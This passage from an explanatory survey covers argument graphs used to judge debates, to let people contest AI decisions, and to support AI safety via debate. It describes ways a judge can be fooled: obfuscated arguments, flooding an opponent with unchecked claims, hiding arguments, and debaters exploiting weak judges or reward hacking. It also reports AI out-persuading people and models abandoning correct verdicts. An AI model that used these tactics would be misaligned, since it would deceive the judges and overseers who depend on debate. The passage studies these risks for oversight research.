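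Human judgements of attacks are not fully reliable either. Cunningham and colleagues had experts in EU politics label pairs of statements from European Parliament debates as support, attack or neither. Two experts gave the same label to 76.6 per cent of the pairs. Their chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.30 to 0.54, depending on the topic.

### Predicting who won real debates

There is no answer key for which arguments are best, so researchers often test judges on whether they can identify who won. Han and colleagues did this with 2,186 questions from six collections of human debates and discussions, after removing any statement of the outcome from the transcripts.

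Their method, Qnt-Arg, works like an ArgLLM but bases its arguments on what each person in the debate said. For each speaker, a language model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) writes an argument for or against the proposed outcome, such as "the affirmative side wins". In the deeper version, it then writes arguments that support or attack those arguments. The same model scores each argument and link. A *decision model*, which returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of text, supplies the outcome's starting score.

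| Collection | What the correct answer records | Direct prompt | Decision model alone | ArgLLM | Qnt-Arg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change My View (online) | Whether a reply changed the original poster's mind | 68.5% | 70.3% | 61.2% | 70.9% |
| DebateArt (online) | Whether the side for the motion won | 70.2% | 77.7% | 63.8% | 76.6% |
| CEDAR (Chinese debates) | Whether the affirmative side won | 58.3% | 66.5% | 51.7% | 67.9% |
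| IQ2 (Oxford-style) | Which side gained more audience support | 59.0% | 60.0% | 48.6% | 60.0% |
| US Supreme Court | Whether the petitioner won | 77.0% | 76.6% | 65.2% | 81.0% |
| Wikipedia deletion debates | What the discussion decided | 97.4% | 97.8% | 83.6% | 97.8% |
| All | | 74.4% | 77.0% | 64.6% | 78.4% |

Overall, the decision model alone was the best of the simpler methods, and Qnt-Arg beat it by 1.4 points, or 31 questions. On the Supreme Court cases, asking the language model five times and taking a vote scored 83.6 per cent, higher than either.

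The starting score accounts for a large part of Qnt-Arg's result. With a neutral start of 0.5, accuracy falls to 74.7 per cent, about the same as with a direct prompt. If the model also gives each argument one combined score instead of scoring the argument and its link separately, accuracy falls to 72.4 per cent. Arguments in the second layer add only 0.1 points.

The DF-QuAD formula does seem to help, though. When Han and colleagues gave the language model the same arguments, links, scores and starting probability and asked it to decide instead, it was right only 75.1 per cent of the time. It failed to use or misused information that DF-QuAD used well.

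Han and colleagues also checked when the graph improved on the decision model's first guess. Where the model's confidence in that guess was at least 0.8, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. This lowered accuracy in the group by 0.63 percentage points, which implies about 1,270 questions. On the remaining 900 or so, the graph produced a net gain of 39 correct answers, or about 4 points. It would therefore make sense to use the graph only when confidence in the first guess is low, but a threshold chosen from these results would need testing on new debates.

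The decision model may not be a very independent source, either. According to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the errors of two such models, including the one in this experiment, correlate with those of language models.

Most of the correct answers in the table record who persuaded an audience, a poster or a group of voters, not who was right. One IQ2 motion was that we should accept performance-enhancing drugs in competitive sports. The side for the motion gained 19 points of audience support, and the other side lost 4. The decision model gave the winning side a probability of only 0.385. In Qnt-Arg's graph, two second-layer arguments cast doubt on whether emotional anecdotes would win over undecided voters. They weakened two attacks on the predicted win, which raised the final score from 0.492, a wrong prediction, to 0.526. Because the graph reached the correct answer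 through arguments about what persuades an audience, its result is not evidence about whether sport should accept the drugs.

The Supreme Court and Wikipedia collections differ a little because judges and editors are supposed to apply rules. But their decisions are public, so a model may have memorized some of them in training, even when the transcript leaves them out.

In Han and colleagues' fact-checking tests, grounded semantics usually excluded nothing (see the previous section). Their method scored 8.5 points higher than a decision model reading the same passages on CONFACT questions where the graph excluded something, and 2.5 points higher on those where it excluded nothing.

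### Challenging the verdict

An argument graph can also handle a dispute between a person and an AI system. The person challenges an argument, a score or an attack in the graph, and the program recomputes the verdict. Researchers call a system *contestable* if people can challenge its decisions in this way.

In *ArgLLM-App*, a user types a claim, such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030", and sees a graph of arguments for and against it. The user can move a slider to change the confidence in any of these arguments, add a supporting or attacking argument, or upload a PDF as a source. The user can also object in the chat, and the program adds the objection to the graph as an argument.

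Suppose the app shows the earlier graph about whether Kepler's works were once banned in Spain, with the claim at about 0.75. A user attacks the supporting argument, that his works were controversial, by adding, with a confidence of 0.9, that a controversial book need not be banned. The supporting argument falls from 0.85 to 0.085 and the claim to 0.27, so the answer changes from true to false. The user can see why the answer changed, but the calculation doesn't check whether a confidence of 0.9 was justified.

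Someone can also challenge the weight of a link. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that starts from the score they want and works out which weights would produce it. The program measures how much the claim's score responds to each weight, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats. In the example of closing a street to cars, the claim first scores 0.35 under DF-QuAD. Reducing the weight of the objection that shops would lose customers from 1 to 0.5 raises the score to 0.5, and a weight of about 0.17 raises it to 0.6. Even a weight of 0 gives only 0.65, so changing this weight alone cannot raise the score further.

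This method is useful for film recommendations, an application Yin and colleagues have in mind, because the weights there can represent a viewer's tastes. In a debate, it lets someone choose the verdict first and then find weights to justify it. The changed weights remain visible, so an opponent can ask why customers should count for only a sixth of what they did before.

### Corrections that last

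In ArgLLM-App, a correction affects only one question. Dejl and colleagues designed ArgEval, the system that recommends brain tumour treatments, so that corrections carry over to later patients. Every patient's graph comes from the same general graph, so a change to a general argument affects every later patient to whom that argument applies.

They demonstrated this with one patient for whom a version of ArgEval had ranked two unsuitable treatments, a high dose of radiotherapy and surgery, above a suitable drug. They raised the scores of the arguments against the radiotherapy slightly and lowered the scores of the arguments for it. ArgEval had not recognised that a tumour in the thalamus rules out surgery, so they clarified two of the descriptions it uses to read patient records.

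These changes raised the share of recommendations that matched the reference labels from 80.1 to 87.8 per cent across 360 artificial patients. The underlying language model did about as well when asked directly, though ArgEval ranked the treatments better. The researchers chose the corrections themselves and deliberately started from a version that performed only moderately well, so it is unclear whether doctors using the system would make equally good corrections. A mistaken correction would also affect recommendations for later patients.

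*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) notes that users of contestable systems may add misleading evidence, deliberately or not. It suggests restricting who can contribute and giving more weight to trusted sources. Both measures would help, but they would also make it harder for an outsider with a valid objection to change the result.

### Who decides whether a challenge succeeds?

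In *Arguing with AI*, the journalism scholar Nick Diakopoulos (2026) raises a more basic objection, that AI systems can't and shouldn't referee challenges to themselves. In his example, a bank's AI system rejects a loan application. The explanation is that the applicant's debts are too high relative to income, and the justification is a norm, the bank's policy on responsible lending. The applicant can dispute the explanation, perhaps because the bank has the wrong figure for the debts, or the justification, perhaps because a fair-lending rule should override the policy.

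An argument graph can represent both challenges. In ASPIC+, the claim that the figure is wrong undermines a premise, and the fair-lending rule supports an argument for the opposite conclusion, which wins if that rule has priority. But somebody has to decide whether the figure is wrong and which rule has priority, and in a real dispute the bank controls the data and the system. Diakopoulos points out that organisations may withhold information, delay, or deny responsibility, which no formula can prevent.

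ArgLLM-App leaves the decision to its user, who can move the sliders until they get the answer they want. This is fine for someone thinking through a question alone, but a bank would never let an applicant do it. If the bank's own model scored the applicant's objections instead, it would be judging challenges to its own decision. Language models may do this poorly. According to *Jagged Judges* (2026), leading models often changed their verdicts when challenged, and mostly moved away from the correct answer.

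The remaining option is review by an independent person or body that can see the system's reasons and has the authority to overturn the decision. A saved graph would make the review easier by showing which premise, score or priority each side disputes and whether the decision depends on it.

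## Whether a formal judge rewards the truthful side

A person who reviews a loan decision can understand the debts, the income and the bank's policy, but some work by AI systems, such as a large change to a complex program, may be too complicated for any reviewer to check alone. In *AI safety debate*, a proposal for such cases, two AI systems argue opposite sides so that a weaker judge can reach the right answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic game. Both systems see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements. A person reads the exchange and picks the winner, and the systems learn by playing to win.

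In their example, two debaters are asked where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Unless Alice has a reply, Bob wins. The full case would also cover beaches, weather and many other places, but the judge follows a single line of argument. If both debaters play well, that line is evidence about all the others, because a debater with a better line would have used it. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

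Irving and colleagues support this hope with an analogy from complexity theory that replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time program. Working alone, the program can solve the problems in P. If one system shows it a solution to check, it can solve those in NP. If a second system can then object, the program can solve problems of whether some answer survives every objection. These are on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, as is sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

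Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, and must also give the totals for the lower and upper halves. If her overall total is false, either the two halves don't add up to it or at least one of them is false, and Bob points to the error. They repeat this with the half Bob picks until, after about 100 halvings, one number is left and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge never counts the primes, but Bob has to know which half is wrong every time.

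They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only the pixels revealed to it. One program argued for the right digit and another for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing a total of six pixels. From six random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4 per cent of the digits. When the programs chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time.

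### Questions that defeat an honest debater

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, generalised the digit experiment into a model called *feature debate*. The world is a list of features, and the question is about some function of them. The debaters know every feature and reveal one per turn. They can't lie about a feature, because the judge could check it. After a fixed number of turns, the judge applies Bayes' rule to what they revealed. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's resulting belief wins.

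If the answer depends on no more features than one debater has turns, honesty wins, since that debater can reveal them all. With just one more feature, the judge can end up completely wrong. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause trouble, which we can illustrate with 20 safety valves in a factory:

- *Unfair* questions need more evidence on one side. Suppose all 20 valves are open, and the question is whether they are. With ten turns, the honest debater can reveal ten open valves. A judge who thinks each remaining valve is as likely to be closed as open still gives the true answer a probability of only 1 in 1,024. The liar just has to talk about something else.
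- *Unstable* questions stay unsettled until the end. If the question is whether the number of open valves is odd, each newly revealed open valve reverses the answer so far. A judge who expects the rest to be closed will be confident after every turn and change sides each time.
- *Stalling* questions let a debater raise an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The judge's belief collapses, and the honest debater has to spend a turn, or several, explaining the problem away.

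Pros and cons cause less trouble when they are independent evidence, because the judge then adds up the logarithms of their likelihood ratios and the order of the arguments makes no difference.

### Do argument frameworks help?

Kovařík and Carey found Dung's frameworks less relevant to studying such debates because the frameworks focus on nonmonotonic reasoning, in which claims can be retracted, and take the arguments and their structure as given. Kovařík and Carey wanted to study how arguments relate to a model of the world.

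The point about retraction is weaker than it looks, because an argument stays in Dung's graph and only its status changes. But it does identify a gap, since nothing in the graph commits speakers to what they have said. In the burglary case, the lawyer could argue both that the suspect was in Leeds and that she was near Bristol, and preferred semantics would accept her denial because the lawyer made both arguments.

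Kovařík and Carey think that the formal persuasion dialogues Prakken surveyed in 2006 suit AI debate better. In these dialogues, a speaker can typically make a claim, ask why, give reasons, concede or retract. A *protocol* determines which moves are legal, and *effect rules* determine how each move changes the speakers' commitments. The protocol could make the lawyer retract Leeds before claiming Bristol. Some evidence suggests that holding speakers to their claims helps the honest side. In the digit experiment, the honest program won 88.9 per cent of the time when the liar had to name one wrong digit in advance, but 74.4 per cent when the liar won if the judge picked any wrong digit.

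Structured argumentation only partly answers the other objection. ASPIC+ derives attacks from premises and rules, but nothing connects the rules to the world. The constellations approach doesn't connect them either, because its probabilities measure how likely an argument is to come up, not how likely it is to be true. Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling the world as a Bayesian network, so that each argument makes a claim about a variable's value. They add that such networks are hard to obtain and take a lot of computation to use.

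Structured arguments help with unfair questions. In assumption-based argumentation, the honest debater can assume that all 20 valves are open, and the assumption stands until the opponent shows that one is closed. This takes one turn instead of 20. Stalling is harder to prevent because, although a solver does not tire, whoever checks the attacks may. The question about an odd number of valves remains difficult because an argument that leaves out even one valve provides no information about the answer.

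### Why the last speaker wins

In a debate that follows a single line of argument, each argument after the first attacks the one before it. Nothing attacks the last argument, so it is accepted. The one before it is therefore rejected, the one before that is accepted, and so on back to the first argument, which is accepted only if the number of arguments is odd. Because the speakers alternate, an odd number also means that the first speaker spoke last. The last speaker therefore always wins under grounded, preferred and stable semantics.

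| Arguments in the chain | Last speaker | First argument, Dung's semantics | First argument, h-categoriser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First speaker | Accepted | 1 |
| 2 | Opponent | Rejected | 0.5 |
| 3 | First speaker | Accepted | 0.67 |
| 4 | Opponent | Rejected | 0.6 |
| 5 | First speaker | Accepted | 0.63 |

The h-categoriser reduces the effect of the last argument as the chain gets longer, but the score still rises or falls depending on which side spoke last.

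This would be fine if debaters stopped when they had no good reply, as Irving and colleagues intend. But a language model can always produce something that looks like a reply, so the judge has to check whether each attack is genuine. If a checker wrongly accepts 5 per cent of false attacks and its errors are independent, a debater who can try 20 different false attacks has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted. Limiting attempts helps, and so does giving the honest side several independent objections, since one false attack can't defeat them all.

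However, this second defence conflicts with a rule that makes short debates possible. Irving and colleagues want a debater to lose if the opponent refutes any one of the debater's points, so that the judge can ignore the rest. In an argument graph, a claim with two independent reasons survives the loss of one. A formal judge that followed Dung would therefore have to examine more of the debate than Irving and colleagues intended. For arguments that combine several weak reasons, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each reason, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if the stated confidence is too high.

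Kovařík and Carey suggest testing a debate by rerunning it with the order of speakers reversed. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

### Reasons to hide an argument

A debater can also mislead by leaving something out. Rahwan and Larson describe *mechanism design* as the part of game theory that designs rules so that self-interested players behave in a desirable way, such as telling the truth. *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, their 2008 paper, applies it to argument graphs. Each speaker privately knows some arguments and decides which to submit, and the semantics then evaluates the combined graph. The rules are *strategy-proof* if no speaker can do better by misreporting what they know.

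The first results assumed that speakers want as many of their arguments accepted as possible. Rahwan and Larson's *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics* considers the more realistic case of a speaker who cares about one *focal* argument.

The burglary graph shows how grounded semantics can reward hiding evidence. Suppose the suspect's lawyer has statements from the waiter and the ticket inspector, and only wants the court to accept the suspect's denial. If the lawyer submits both, the statements attack each other and the denial stays undecided. If the lawyer submits only the waiter's, nothing attacks it, so it defeats the argument that the suspect has no alibi, and the court accepts the denial.

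The inspector's statement affects the denial by two routes. It helps by attacking the argument that she has no alibi. It also does harm, by a route of three arrows, because it attacks the waiter's statement, which attacks that same argument. Hiding an argument can help only if some route from it to the focal argument has an odd number of arrows. A speaker whose arguments have no such route has no reason to hide any of them under grounded semantics. Preferred semantics accepts the denial whether the lawyer presents either statement or both, so in this case the lawyer has no reason to hide anything. Pan, Larson and Rahwan, in *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*, study more generally when speakers have no reason to hide arguments under preferred semantics.

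A party with no reason to hide arguments may still have a reason to lie. A lawyer who invents a third witness, for example, gains if nobody can contradict that witness. If everybody submits their arguments at once, nobody gets the last word, but invented arguments also go unanswered.

### A flaw that nobody can find

In the debate about primes, Bob always knew which half of the range contained the error. Irving and colleagues' theorem guarantees this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, which a liar can exploit.

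RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes. Suppose a liar argues that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X, and none between X and the square root of RSA-2048. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so an honest opponent knows that one of the two statements is false. But to say which, the opponent would have to find a factor, and nobody is known to have done that. This is an example of the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that the problem arose without prompting in experiments that Elizabeth Barnes reported in 2020.

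An argument graph can record the objection that one of several premises must be false, for example as a joint attack. But a liar can make the same objection to a long and correct proof, and the graph looks the same in both cases. The weakest-link principle makes this problem worse because it ignores how small risks of error add up over a long argument.

One solution is to make debaters write out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues attribute this approach to an earlier paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), whose protocols let the honest side win with a polynomial amount of computation. But the argument has to be short enough to write out, so this approach loses much of the advantage of examining only one line.

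In *prover-estimator debate*, the *prover*, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims, and the *estimator*, Bob, only has to give each one a probability. Alice then picks one of Bob's probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. For RSA-2048, Bob could give each of the liar's two statements a probability of about a half. To win, Alice would have to show that one of these probabilities is wrong in a particular direction, and she can't find the factor either. Bob wins if neither of them can locate the flaw.

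Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice without needing much more computation than she does. An honest Alice wins if she can break her claim into smaller ones in a *stable* way, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't much change the probability of the whole. They compare this to a programmer who supplies enough overlapping tests that doubt about any one of them hardly matters. The protocol rejects correct arguments that have no stable version, which is a safer mistake than accepting incorrect ones. In July 2026, they corrected an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier version's definition of stability.

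This answers obfuscation better than any of the semantics does, because Bob can doubt an argument without locating its flaw. But the result assumes that a person can judge the smallest claims correctly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists what else a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI system honest. The system must have become good at debate, doing well at debate must imply that it is mostly honest, it must stay honest after deployment, and its users must be able to tolerate some errors.

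### When debate has helped real judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate works with real judges. The judges were people and language models, and the debates covered 100 pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic airliners. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement and another for the false one, with three turns each. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. In a comparison called *consultancy*, a single model argued for either the true or the false statement.

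| Judge and method | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

People gained 16 points but finished only about 8 points above guessing. By design, about half of them had started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. The language models probably knew many of the facts already, so debate had less to add, but it still made the small model Gemma much worse.

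*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, where a program can check the answers. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a scale that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. It made no difference in the other two.

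In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. These traits plausibly explain the success, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from a single good objection. On tasks like these, a formal judge would gain little from working out which objections survive rebuttal, and much more from reliably checking the first objection.

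The debaters in these experiments had not been trained to win. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of debate training. In one, training reduced *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. In the other, training with a weaker model as judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

### More claims than anyone can check

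A debater trained to win may learn to persuade instead of telling the truth, and AI systems have become very good at persuading. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a person. The AI systems moved opinions about 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare for about eight hours. In the fourth, an AI system increased charitable donations, relative to a neutral conversation, by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

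The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, it made an average of 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than coached debaters. Across the kinds of persuader, the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75 per cent for the number of accurate claims. People also rarely noticed falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up.

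When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Each person had also heard only one side, so the experiments resemble consultancy more than debate.

A formal judge would remove some of this advantage. Under Dung's semantics, neither fluent writing nor any number of refuted objections affects the result. The graph would also show which claims nobody had answered, and a protocol could stop a debater from changing their story. People could then focus on narrow questions, such as whether a particular attack is genuine. None of these experiments tested such an arrangement. GRASP and Han and colleagues' method both judged debates with a formula, but they predicted who won, not who was right, and GRASP's tests measured agreement between judges.

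But volume would still be a problem, because Dung's semantics accept any argument that nobody attacks. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes, and 37 claims in that time come to about one every 23 seconds. An opponent who can't check them that fast leaves some false ones unattacked, and the formal judge accepts them. A protocol could limit each side to a few claims per turn, as Carro and colleagues did by capping turns at 100 words. That gives the opponent time to reply, but somebody still has to check whether the claims are true.
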